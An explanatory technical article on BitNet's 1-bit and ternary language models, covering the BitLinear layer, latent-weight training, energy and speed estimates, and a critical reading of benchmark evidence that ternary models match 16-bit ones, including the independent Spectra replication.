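# BitNet and the claim that 1-bit language models can match full precision

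## How BitNet trains a model with 1-bit weights, and what the 2023 paper found

BitNet is a method for training large language models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, take only two or three possible values. An ordinary large language model has billions of weights and stores each as a 16-bit floating-point number. Microsoft Research and collaborators at two Chinese universities introduced BitNet in 2023 with binary weights, which are either -1 or +1 and need one bit each. In 2024 they added zero as a third value and named this ternary version BitNet b1.58, because three values carry log2 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The term "1-bit model" loosely covers all of these.

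*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known claim in this line of work, that ternary models match "full precision", meaning models with 16-bit weights. "Match" can mean equal loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. (Papers often give perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss; lower is better for both.) It can also mean equal scores on benchmark tests, or equal quality for the same memory or running cost. The last is much easier to achieve, because a 1-bit model can fit many more weights in the same memory. The binary models of 2023 matched full precision in at least one of these senses but not all.

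### Weights, memory and the speed of generation

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. To compute each output, the layer multiplies every input by the weight in the matching position of one row and adds up the products. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model from the 2023 experiments, the lists are 4,096 numbers long, so a single square matrix holds about 16.8 million weights.

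A language model writes one token at a time and needs all its weights for each one. In an example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a processor running a 16-bit model with 70 billion parameters must fetch 140 GB of weights from memory for each token. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch it again for the next token. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the time for a pass, as long as the model fits in memory, as roughly the larger of the time to fetch the weights (their size in bytes divided by the memory's bandwidth) and the time to do the arithmetic. If memory delivers 2,000 GB per second, fetching 140 GB takes 0.07 seconds, which limits the model to about 14 tokens per second however fast the chip can multiply. At one bit per weight, the same 70 billion weights take up 8.75 GB, and the limit rises sixteenfold.

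Low-bit weights speed up a model only when memory access takes longer than arithmetic. On one small board in *LazyWeights*, arithmetic takes longer, so loading fewer bytes saves little time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, point out that a model reads its prompt in parallel, so each weight it loads serves many tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. They also note that for long texts, the model's stored record of earlier tokens can rival the weights in size. Low-bit weights do not shrink that record. Still, for one user waiting for an answer, loading the weights is usually the bottleneck. Measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) show that the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, become limited by weight loading once generation begins.

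The usual way to shrink weights is post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished 16-bit model. GPTQ, a widely used method, can round a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits in only a few GPU-hours, according to Patel and Singh. But the model was trained to work with the exact weights, and rounding to one or two bits preserves very little of each value. BitNet uses native training, which rounds the weights from the first step so that the model is optimized to work with rounded weights. This requires training a new model from scratch.

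### The BitLinear layer

*BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) kept the standard Transformer design but replaced its ordinary matrix layers with a layer called BitLinear, which works in five steps.

The layer first normalizes its inputs, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation so that their variance is about 1. Rounding the weights changes the typical size of the layer's outputs, and normalizing at this point restores their variance to that of a 16-bit layer, which keeps training stable. In a comparison of binary models, normalizing here gave a better perplexity (20.34) than the placement usual in GPT-style models (22.11).

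Next, the layer rounds the activations to 8 bits. It finds the largest absolute value, scales all the activations so that this value becomes 127, and rounds each one to a whole number. In an example from the lead author's slides (Wang, 2025, *The Era of 1-bit LLM*), the activations 0.3350, 0.6239 and -0.4644 become 68, 127 and -95, and the layer stores the factor 0.0049 to convert them back.

Then it rounds the weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *BitNet*, set out both rules:

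- **Binary (2023).** Subtract the mean of the matrix from every weight and keep only the sign, +1 or -1. The scale is the mean absolute value of the original weights.
- **Ternary (2024).** Divide every weight by the mean absolute value of the matrix and round to the nearest of -1, 0 and +1. The scale is that same mean absolute value.

The layer then computes the product of the rounded weights and rounded activations with almost no multiplication. It adds an input if the weight is +1, subtracts it if the weight is -1, and skips it if the weight is 0. Finally, it rescales the sums by the weight scale and the activation factor to return the outputs to their ordinary range.

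A row of four weights shows the difference between the rules. The weights are (0.9, -0.2, 0.05, -0.6) and the unrounded inputs are (2, 1, -3, 4). The weights have a mean of 0.0375 and a mean absolute value of 0.4375.

| Rule | Weights used | Sum | Scale | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9, -0.2, 0.05, -0.6 | -0.95 | none | -0.95 |
| Ternary | 1, 0, 0, -1 | -2 | 0.4375 | -0.875 |
| Binary | 1, -1, 1, -1 | -6 | 0.4375 | -2.625 |

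Most of the binary error comes from the third weight. Its exact value is 0.05, which contributes -0.15. The binary rule cannot represent a value near zero, so it replaces the weight with +0.4375, which contributes -1.3125. The ternary rule sets the weight to zero. Ma and colleagues call this ability to ignore an input "feature filtering" and give it as the reason that including zero makes the models stronger.

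These numbers show what the zero adds, and other numbers would make the ternary rule look less accurate. Even here, the result is partly luck. Dropping the two small weights removes -0.35 from the sum, and rounding the two large ones adds an error of -0.275, so the errors mostly cancel. A real row also has thousands of weights, which native training adjusts to suit the rounding.

BitNet keeps some parts of the model in higher precision, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and turn the final list back into probabilities for the next token. The embeddings stay in higher precision because choosing the next token requires accurate probabilities. The 2023 experiments used a 16,000-token vocabulary, so one embedding table holds roughly a tenth of the parameters in the smallest model and under half a percent of those in the largest.

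### The energy estimate

According to Wang's slides, multiplying by a square matrix with n rows takes n² multiplications in a 16-bit layer and n + 1 in BitLinear. For n = 4,096, that is 16.8 million compared with 4,097. The number of additions stays the same, but BitLinear adds 8-bit integers, which takes far less compute.

Wang and colleagues estimated energy use from these operation counts and published per-operation figures, some of them from the engineer Mark Horowitz. On a 7-nanometre chip, a 16-bit multiplication uses 0.34 picojoules, a 16-bit addition 0.16 and an 8-bit integer addition 0.007. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model and an input of 512 tokens, they calculated a total of 1.68 joules at 16 bits and 0.06 joules for BitNet, a factor of 28. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) had used Horowitz's figures to argue for binary networks well before large language models.

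These energy figures are calculated rather than measured on a chip, and they count only arithmetic. Patel and Singh cite Horowitz's figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory in older, 45-nanometre technology. Those 64 bits hold four 16-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes 325 to 650 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules to multiply and add at the same 45 nanometres. When 512 tokens are processed in parallel, they can all share one fetch, but when tokens are generated one at a time, each fetch serves only one, and arithmetic is a small fraction of the total energy. Shrinking weights from 16 bits to 1 also reduces weight traffic, but by a factor of 16 at most, so the estimated factor of 28 shouldn't be expected in that setting. The estimate also understates the energy of addition by treating every addition as 8-bit, since a running sum of 4,096 8-bit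 numbers soon outgrows 8 bits. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later reported measured speedups of 1.37 to 6.17 times on ordinary processors, for ternary models running on their bitnet.cpp software.

### Latent weights, and why training gets no cheaper

Training improves a model by making many tiny changes to its weights, but a weight that can only be -1 or +1 cannot change by a tiny amount. BitNet therefore keeps a second, high-precision copy of every weight, called the latent weight. Each training step rounds the latent weights to -1 or +1, runs the model with the rounded weights, and measures the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, and the optimizer uses the gradient to update the latent weights. Once training ends, the model needs only the rounded weights to run.

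The second weight in the worked example, -0.2, illustrates this under the ternary rule. Suppose every update lowers it by 0.001 and the other three weights don't change. For 21 updates the rounded weight stays at 0 and the model behaves almost exactly as before. The 22nd update brings the latent weight to -0.222, whose magnitude is just over half the mean absolute value, so the rounded weight changes to -1. Without a latent copy, rounding would have erased each of those updates. In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason most quantized training, at 8 bits as well as at 1, still keeps a high-precision "master" copy.

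Rounding also blocks ordinary gradient-based training. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and no gradient would reach the latent weights. BitNet uses the straight-through estimator, a 2013 technique that ignores the rounding in the backward pass and applies the gradient for each rounded weight directly to its latent weight. This gradient is mathematically incorrect, but its direction is right often enough for training to work.

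Training starts slowly because many early updates don't flip any 1-bit weights. Wang and colleagues tried several remedies and concluded that the simplest and best was a higher learning rate, which makes every update larger. In their stability test, the binary model converged at a peak learning rate of 0.001, while the 16-bit model diverged. They add in the journal version that the size of a latent weight works as a confidence score, because a weight further from the threshold takes more evidence to flip. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero, therefore makes 1-bit weights flip more often, and their later recipe switches it off halfway through training.

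BitNet as published reduces the resources needed to run a model, but not those needed to train it. During training, the gradients, latent weights and optimizer's running averages all stay in high precision. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, counts 97 bits per weight for BitNet-style training: a 32-bit latent weight, two 32-bit averages for the common optimizer Adam, and the sign itself. Ordinary 32-bit training with Adam needs 96. A binary model with 100 million weights therefore takes up 12.5 MB when finished but needs about 1.2 GB of training state. Training also takes no less computation. In the training code that Wang and colleagues published, the layer converts its rounded numbers back to floating point and passes them to the standard multiplication routine. According to a comment in the code, making this efficient would require further work on the low-level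 software.

Training may not always need a master copy of the weights. Nikdan and colleagues removed it at 8 and 4 bits with little loss of quality, and Bonin replaced the latent weights of binary models with a small buffer of 2 to 8 bits. With the 8-bit buffer and a cap on update size, the loss stayed within 3% of the standard recipe's, though the largest of those models had only 19 million binary weights. Bonin traces the standard recipe to BinaryConnect, a 2015 method for binary neural networks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues added a version that worked in language models with billions of parameters.

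### The 2023 experiment

Wang and colleagues trained binary models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, along with 16-bit baselines on the same English text. Every model in the scaling experiments was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, in 40,000 updates of about 256,000 tokens each. That is very little for the large models, since it gives the 30-billion-parameter BitNet only about a third of a token per parameter. Meta trained its LLaMA 2 models on 2 trillion tokens.

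At 6.7 billion parameters, the 2023 BitNet paper compares the binary model with its 16-bit counterpart and with versions of a 16-bit model rounded to lower precision after training. The accuracy figure is the mean over four multiple-choice tests of commonsense reading, on which random guessing averages 43.8%.

| Model (6.7B parameters) | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
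| 16-bit Transformer | 16 | 15.19 | 57.8 |
| SmoothQuant, after training | 8 | 15.67 | 56.7 |
| GPTQ, after training | 4 | 16.05 | 52.9 |
| QuIP, after training | 2 | 70.43 | 49.0 |
| SmoothQuant, after training | 1 | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 44.4 |
| BitNet, native | 1 | 17.07 | 55.9 |

The bottom rows give strong evidence for native training. Rounding a finished model to one bit makes it unusable, while BitNet still works as a language model at one bit and beats both 2-bit methods in the test by a wide margin.

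BitNet does not match the 16-bit model on loss or accuracy. Its perplexity is 12% higher and its accuracy about two points lower, when the 16-bit model is only 14 points above guessing. The comparison with 4-bit GPTQ is less clear, because GPTQ predicts text better but scores three points worse on the tests. Most of that gap comes from one test, Winograd, where BitNet leads by 66.3 to 57.2. GPTQ is a point ahead on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Four tests with scores this close to chance seem a weak basis for ranking the two. BitNet's matrices take a quarter of the memory of GPTQ's. A comparison at equal memory would use a 4-bit model of about 1.7 billion parameters, and would probably be considerably more favorable to BitNet.

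The other main result is that the loss of binary models can be predicted from their size. Wang and colleagues fitted the curve L(N) = aN^b + c to the binary models up to 6.7 billion parameters, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and c the part of the loss that does not shrink with size. The curve accurately predicted the loss of the 13-billion and 30-billion models. Binary training thus scales as predictably as ordinary training, at least over this range. They also reported that the gap to the 16-bit models narrows with size. The journal version gives a loss gap of 0.5 at 125 million parameters and 0.09 at 100 billion, which they took as a sign that binary models with trillions of parameters could train without any loss of quality.

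The data give that reading only limited support. The largest model trained had 30 billion parameters, so the figure for 100 billion is an extrapolation. The plotted losses also appear to be in base-2 units, judging by the perplexities at 6.7 billion parameters. If so, a gap of 0.09 still means a perplexity about 6% higher. Every model was also trained on the same 10 billion tokens, so the larger ones saw far less text per parameter. The gap may have narrowed because of model size, or because the large models had too little data to make full use of 16-bit weights, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

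Binary models perform much better than 16-bit models at the same computed energy use. By the per-operation estimate, running a 30-billion-parameter BitNet takes about as much energy as running a 16-bit model with 760 million parameters. This comparison has the same omissions as the estimate. Wang acknowledges in slides that binary models would need more than 100 billion parameters to match 16-bit models of the same size, and gives this as the reason the group looked for a rule that could match them with fewer parameters.

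## Microsoft's evidence that ternary models match 16-bit ones

In February 2024, Ma and colleagues tested ternary models against 16-bit models that they had trained themselves. In April 2025, Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T and compared it with finished models from other developers. The 2024 runs come close to isolating the effect of weight precision. In the 2025 comparison, the models also differ in size, data and training method, so the results can't be attributed to precision alone.

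### The matched runs on 100 billion tokens

Ma and colleagues trained ternary and 16-bit models at three sizes. The 16-bit models were their own reproductions of LLaMA, Meta's openly released design, and the ternary ones used the same components. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and articles. In the table below, perplexity is averaged over two standard text collections, WikiText2 and C4, and accuracy is averaged over seven tests of commonsense and simple science.

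| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, ternary | Accuracy, 16-bit (%) | Accuracy, ternary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700M | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| 1.3B | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| 3B | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| 3.9B | none trained | 9.62 | none trained | 51.2 |

Compared with a 16-bit model of the same size, the ternary model's perplexity is 4.4% higher at 700 million parameters, 0.4% higher at 1.3 billion and 1.3% lower at 3 billion. At the two smaller sizes, the ternary model is behind on both measures. Ma and colleagues concluded that ternary models match full precision "starting from a 3B size", which suggests that larger models match too, but they trained both kinds of model only up to 3 billion parameters. Their claim of equal loss and equal scores at equal size therefore depends on one pair of training runs, and they report no repeat runs to show how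 much such figures vary by chance.

The ternary model's accuracy lead at 3 billion parameters is weak evidence that it is better than the 16-bit model. It loses four of the seven tests, each by less than a point, and wins ARC-Challenge (28.3 to 25.6), OpenbookQA (26.6 to 24.6) and WinoGrande (59.3 to 58.2). Most of its lead comes from ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, where the 16-bit model did about as well as guessing, since questions have four options and guessing scores about 25%. OpenbookQA also has only 500 test questions, so a two-point lead is ten answers. A tie seems the fair reading, which is still remarkable because the ternary weights carry a tenth of the bits.

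Perplexity is a steadier measure, but the ternary model's lead on it is odd. A 16-bit matrix can hold any set of ternary weights together with their scale, so if the ternary model predicts text better, the cause must be the way the two models were built and trained, or chance.

The two models were trained differently, with settings that Wang and colleagues published in the 2025 journal version. The 3-billion-parameter ternary model had a peak learning rate of 0.0012, which dropped to 0.0008 halfway through, when they also switched off weight decay. The 16-bit model had a rate of 0.0002 and kept its weight decay throughout. They explain that 16-bit models became unstable at higher rates in early trials, and that previous work had already tuned the usual rates. Using the best settings for each kind of model is fairer than using the same settings for both. But they print no results from those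 trials, so it's unclear whether a modest increase, say to 0.0004, would have closed the 1.3% gap. BitLinear also normalizes the inputs of every matrix, including two in each layer whose inputs LLaMA doesn't normalize.

The journal version also includes training-loss curves, which still show a slight gap at 3 billion parameters, evidently in favor of the 16-bit model. Wang and colleagues suggest that ternary models may generalize better and overfit less. But overfitting mostly comes from training on the same text repeatedly, and 100 billion tokens is less than a tenth of RedPajama. If each passage came up only once, the training loss also measures performance on unseen text, and on a wider mix of text than WikiText2 and C4. By that measure, the ternary model had nearly caught up with the 16-bit model at 3 billion parameters.

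In a follow-up FAQ, Ma and colleagues cited the "clear trend" of a narrowing gap as evidence that BitNet would work for larger models. Wang and colleagues add that 4-bit post-training quantization also does less harm to larger models, which they think suggests that big models have redundant parameters. Both points make the extrapolation plausible, but the trend has the same weakness as the one from 2023. The larger models were again trained on less text per parameter, with 143 tokens for the smallest model and only 33 for the largest pair. A 3-billion-parameter pair trained on far more text would be needed to separate the effect of size from that of scarce data.

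### The run on 2 trillion tokens

Ma and colleagues did train one 3-billion-parameter ternary model for much longer, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 670 per parameter. They followed the data recipe of StableLM-3B, a 16-bit model from Stability AI. The ternary model averaged 74.34% on five tests, compared with 73.22% for StableLM-3B. It led on every test, by margins from 0.34 points on ARC-Easy to 1.81 on WinoGrande.

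The two models are roughly equal in size, token count and data recipe, so this comparison is the best evidence in Microsoft's work that ternary models match 16-bit ones when trained on a lot of text. But Ma and colleagues didn't train a 16-bit model for it. They took StableLM's scores from its technical report, so another team had chosen its training settings and run its tests. They also don't report either model's loss. StableLM's full name, StableLM-3B-4E1T, stands for four passes over 1 trillion tokens, so its score at 2 trillion appears to come from the middle of a longer run. Models usually improve markedly as the learning rate falls toward the end of training. A half-trained StableLM would have missed that improvement, which could easily be as large as the 1.1-point difference between the models.

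The journal version came out in June 2025, sixteen months after the original paper. It repeats the three pairs and the StableLM comparison, adds no larger or longer matched run, and lists bigger models and longer training as future work.

### What the figures for 7 to 70 billion parameters measure

The 2024 paper also reports the speed and resource use of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but it gives no perplexity or accuracy at these sizes, so these figures are not evidence of quality. A speed test doesn't need a trained model, because the time a chip takes to multiply by a matrix doesn't depend on whether training has given the entries useful values.

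At 70 billion parameters, the ternary model generated each token 4.1 times as fast as the 16-bit one and used about a seventh of the memory. When serving many requests at once on two 80 GB graphics cards, it produced 2,977 tokens per second, 8.9 times the 16-bit model's 333. The 16-bit weights fill about 140 of the 160 GB and leave room for only 16 requests of 512 tokens at once, while the ternary model handled 176. The throughput gap is this large partly because the 16-bit model barely fits, and it would probably shrink on more cards.

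The results for the small trained models are already strong evidence of a match in the third sense, equal quality for the same memory. In these tests, the ternary model with 3 billion parameters took 2.22 GB, close to the 2.08 GB of the 16-bit model with 700 million. Their perplexities were 9.91 and 12.33. The ternary model was slower, at 1.87 milliseconds per token against 1.18, but it was only a quarter of a millisecond slower than the 16-bit model with 1.3 billion parameters and still predicted text much better. The paper lacks a 4-bit baseline, which matters because someone short of memory would seldom run a 16-bit model.

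Most of Microsoft's later speed figures come from its bitnet.cpp software. Ordinary processors have no 1.58-bit number format, so the software has to pack the weights. The simplest method stores each weight in 2 bits. A denser method stores three weights in 5 bits, or 1.67 bits per weight. Three ternary weights have 27 possible combinations, and all but the all-zero one form pairs with opposite signs, such as (1, 0, -1) and (-1, 0, 1). Counting each pair as one pattern leaves 14 patterns, which fit in 4 bits, and the fifth bit stores the sign. For each group of activations, the software computes the sum for each pattern once and then looks up the results, which replaces most of the arithmetic.

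Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *1-bit AI Infra*, compared this software with llama.cpp, a widely used program, running 16-bit weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an Intel laptop chip, speed rose from 3.30 to 18.75 tokens per second and measured energy fell from 11.3 to 2.0 joules per token. Energy fell by a factor of 5.6, well below the factor of 28 that the 2023 arithmetic estimate gave for a model of similar size. They also ran a 100-billion-parameter model on a single Apple M2 Ultra at 6.58 tokens per second, about the speed at which people read. According to their appendix, the models in these speed tests are "dummy setups". Nobody had trained a ternary model with 100 billion parameters for the test, so it measured only speed, not the quality of the text such a model would produce.

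Microsoft calls its bitnet.cpp software "lossless", which can mislead. In a test on 1,000 prompts, a 700-million-parameter ternary model produced exactly the same text in bitnet.cpp as in 32-bit arithmetic. This shows that packing the weights loses nothing further, but not that the ternary model was as good as a 16-bit one to begin with. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds up to 6.25 times those of 16-bit weights and up to 2.32 times those of a rival 2-bit method. Those baselines all run ternary models, so the comparison doesn't include an ordinary model rounded to 4 bits. The speeds also cover only generating text, not reading prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck and these optimizations no longer apply.

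### How Microsoft trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T

BitNet b1.58 2B4T was the group's first ternary model meant for general use. Ma and colleagues trained it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, at least 50 times as much text per parameter as the 3-billion-parameter pair had. The first half of training used a high learning rate and mostly general web text. About midway, they cut the learning rate abruptly, set weight decay to zero and moved to higher-quality data. The training data also included synthetic mathematics problems.

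Two further stages turned the model into an assistant. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained it on example conversations and instructions, and required a higher learning rate and more passes over the data than 16-bit models of similar size usually need. The second, direct preference optimization, used pairs of answers to train it toward the one that people or other models rated higher. Ma and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which many developers add to improve mathematics and step-by-step reasoning.

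### The comparison with other developers' models

Microsoft ran 16 benchmarks on the finished model and five 16-bit models, all tuned to follow instructions. The table's memory figures exclude embeddings, so dividing a 16-bit model's figure by two bytes gives the number of weights in its matrices. Latency is the time to generate one token on a laptop.

| Model | Matrix weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Mean score | Memory (GB) | Latency (ms) |
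|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 9 | 44.90 | 2.0 | 48 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.7 | 2 | 43.74 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3 | 18 | 55.23 | 2.6 | 65 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.6 | 11 | 48.70 | 3.2 | 67 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 2.4 | 1.1 | 42.05 | 4.8 | 124 |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | about 2 | 4 | 54.19 | 0.4 | 29 |

BitNet comes second, one point behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B and well ahead of the rest. This result shows, as the 2024 runs could not, that ternary training works over trillions of tokens, holds up through fine-tuning, and produces a model that competes with good small models of its day.

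This comparison cannot show that ternary weights don't lower scores, because Ma and colleagues did not train a 16-bit model with the same design and data. Such a model might have scored 54, or it might have scored 60. The other models can't take its place, because some of their differences from BitNet favor BitNet and others favor them. BitNet has about 50% more matrix weights than Qwen, which helps it, but Qwen was trained on more than four times as much text. LLaMA 3.2 1B and Gemma-3 1B were trained partly to imitate larger models (distillation). MiniCPM is the closest in size, but it was trained on the least text. Its score of 4.40 on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K looks more like a problem with answer format than with arithmetic, given that it solves 43.90% of the programming problems. The appendix also lists Qwen2.5 3B among the models evaluated, which would have been a useful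 larger model to compare against, but the score tables have no column for it.

BitNet and Qwen also differ widely on individual tests despite their similar averages, and each wins eight of the sixteen. BitNet leads by nine points on WinoGrande and narrowly on GSM8K (58.38 to 56.79). Qwen leads on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects (60.25 to 53.17), on programming (50.60 to 38.40) and on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 (53.00 to 43.40). The printed average slightly understates Qwen's lead because it combines fifteen percentages with a conversation score out of 10. With all the listed scores on one scale, Qwen leads by an average of 1.4 points.

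BitNet's lower scores on MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA could be because ternary weights store fewer facts, or because it was trained on 4 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. Its good GSM8K score may likewise be due more to the synthetic mathematics in its training data than to its ternary weights.

### Memory and speed on a laptop

Qwen's memory figure of 2.6 GB is 6.5 times BitNet's 0.4 GB, but both figures leave out the embeddings, which BitNet keeps at high precision. BitNet's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens with 2,560 numbers each, so at 16 bits the embedding table takes about 0.66 GB, more than all the ternary weights together. Qwen's embeddings add roughly 0.5 GB. With embeddings included, Qwen takes about 3.1 GB and BitNet about 1.1 GB, a ratio of just under three.

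This probably explains the speeds as well. BitNet took 29 milliseconds per token and Qwen took 65, which makes BitNet about 2.2 times as fast. To choose each token, a model has to score every entry in its vocabulary, which means reading the whole embedding table, so the speed gain is close to what you would expect from the full memory figures. Microsoft later updated bitnet.cpp to support compressing the embeddings.

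BitNet ran in bitnet.cpp and the other models in llama.cpp, so the test compares software as well as models. Microsoft warns on the download page for *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T* that users should not expect speed or energy gains with the standard Transformers library, where the model may run no faster than a 16-bit one. The report's energy figures, 0.028 joules for BitNet and 0.347 for Qwen, are estimated from operation counts and leave out the same things as the 2023 estimates.

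### The comparison with a 4-bit model

For someone choosing a model for a laptop or phone, the more relevant comparison is with a 16-bit model rounded to 4 bits. Ma and colleagues ran three benchmarks on two such versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one made with GPTQ and the other with a similar method called AWQ.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 16-bit | Qwen, 4-bit GPTQ | Qwen, 4-bit AWQ | BitNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
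| MMLU | 60.25 | 58.06 | 57.43 | 53.17 |
| GSM8K | 56.79 | 50.57 | 50.64 | 58.38 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.12 | 47.84 | 45.44 | 53.48 |
| Mean | 55.72 | 52.15 | 51.17 | 55.01 |
| Memory without embeddings (GB) | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that BitNet offers better performance for less memory. The average scores support this, and rounding did lower Qwen's GSM8K score by six points, a drop Wang also stresses in his slides. But the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Even before rounding, Qwen trailed BitNet on two of these three benchmarks, compared with eight of the full sixteen. On programming and MATH-500, the 16-bit Qwen leads BitNet by 12.2 and 9.6 points. Rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen's scores by at most 6.2 points in this table, so the 4-bit versions would probably still lead on both, though Ma and colleagues did not report those scores.

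BitNet's memory advantage also shrinks when 16-bit embeddings are included for both models. BitNet then needs about 1.1 GB and the 4-bit Qwen about 1.2 GB. The table has no latencies for the 4-bit versions. If they fetched weights at the same rate as the 16-bit Qwen, they would take around 25 milliseconds per token, slightly less than BitNet's 29, though unpacking 4-bit numbers would add some time. On these figures, BitNet and a 4-bit Qwen seem closely matched on a laptop, with each better at different tasks.

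BitNet does much better against other 1-bit models. On eleven benchmarks it averages 60.68, while ternary versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3 8B average 50.76 and 49.75. Other groups converted those two from finished 16-bit models with three to four times as many parameters as BitNet. This is evidence that training with ternary weights from the start works better than the conversions available at the time, although the models also differ in their original training.

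### The limits that Microsoft's researchers state

Ma and colleagues call 2B4T a "proof-of-concept" and write that they still need to train models with 7 billion, 13 billion and more parameters, on larger datasets, to find out whether parity with full precision holds. This is more cautious than the 2024 paper, subtitled "All Large Language Models are in 1.58 Bits". In the journal version, Wang and colleagues say their tests covered mainly English comprehension and reasoning, and leave mathematics, programming and other languages to later work. The 2B4T benchmarks, published two months before the journal version, do cover mathematics and programming, but without a matched baseline. Microsoft recommends against using the model in commercial products without further testing.

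In May 2026, the repository for Microsoft's *bitnet.cpp* still listed 2B4T as the only official BitNet model. The other ternary models on its list, with up to 10 billion parameters, came from other groups.

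## What other groups found when they trained ternary models

Microsoft's largest matched pair had 3 billion parameters and only 33 training tokens per parameter, and its longer runs had no 16-bit counterpart. Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Spectra*. The group, based mainly at the company Nolano AI and the Mila institute in Montreal, trained ternary and 16-bit models at nine sizes, from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, or 75 tokens per parameter at the largest size, using text from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They also used GPTQ to round each 16-bit model to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, which made 54 models in all.

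The Spectra models isolate the effect of ternary weights better than Microsoft's models do. They use BitNet's ternary rounding rule but leave the activations unrounded, and they normalize only where LLaMA does. The ternary and 16-bit models were still trained differently. At 3.9 billion parameters, the ternary model's peak learning rate was eight times as high and its batches were half as large, so it was updated twice as many times.

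### Scores and loss at 3.9 billion parameters

The table compares the 3.9-billion-parameter models with two smaller ones. The first score is the average of six commonsense and simple science tests that Microsoft also used. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The memory figures include the embeddings, which all these models keep at 16 bits.

| Model | Memory (GB) | Six-test mean | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
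|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 3.9B | 8.0 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 21.5 | 33.3 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, 3.9B | 2.6 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 17.9 | 32.8 |
| Ternary, 3.9B | 1.3 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, 2.4B | 1.6 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 21.1 | 31.5 |
| 16-bit, 1.1B | 2.3 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 12.9 | 30.0 |

On these benchmarks the ternary model roughly matches its 16-bit counterpart. It is ahead on LAMBADA and behind on the other three measures, always by less than a point. The gap is wider on some individual tests, such as HellaSwag, where the 16-bit model scores 49.7 and the ternary model 48.3.

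The ternary model matches the 16-bit model only at the largest size. It trails by 4.2 points on the six-test mean at 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.9 at 2.4 billion. The gap closes most abruptly on TriviaQA, where the ternary model scores 12.3 and the 16-bit model 20.7 at 2.4 billion parameters, but they tie at 3.9 billion. Kaushal and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge depends on which connections exist and on their signs, not on their strengths. One pair of models seems like limited evidence for that. The 16-bit model gained only 0.8 points between 2.4 and 3.9 billion parameters while the ternary model gained 9, so the tie may partly reflect a weak 16-bit run.

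The two 3.9-billion-parameter models do not match on loss. The ternary one does only about as well on held-out SlimPajama text as the 16-bit model with 1.1 billion parameters. The group also tested both 3.9-billion models on eight other text collections. The ternary model was level or better on Penn Treebank and the LAMBADA passages, and worse on the other six, which include Wikipedia and several large web collections, including C4. Microsoft's 3-billion ternary model had lower perplexity than its 16-bit counterpart on an average of C4 and WikiText2, but it was trained on less than half as much text per parameter as the group's 3.9-billion models.

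The ternary model clearly outperforms the 4-bit model with 2.4 billion parameters, scoring higher in every column while using slightly less memory. This is better evidence than Microsoft's for the third sense of "match", because both models were trained on the same data and the comparison includes a 4-bit baseline. However, training the ternary model took about 60% more computation because it has that many more parameters.

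Kaushal and colleagues also write that their largest ternary models consistently beat 4-bit models with the same number of parameters, but their tables only partly support this. At 3.9 billion parameters, the two tie on MMLU and on the six-test mean. At 2.4 billion, the 4-bit model has the higher mean, 58.5 to 57.3.

### How scores can match when loss does not

Two models can get the same score on a multiple-choice test but differ in loss, because the test depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while loss depends on the probability it gives to each actual next token, averaged over a whole text. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, while another gives the right answer 34% and each wrong answer 22%. Both get the question right, but the second model's loss on it is higher by 0.16, close to the gap between the two Spectra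 models.

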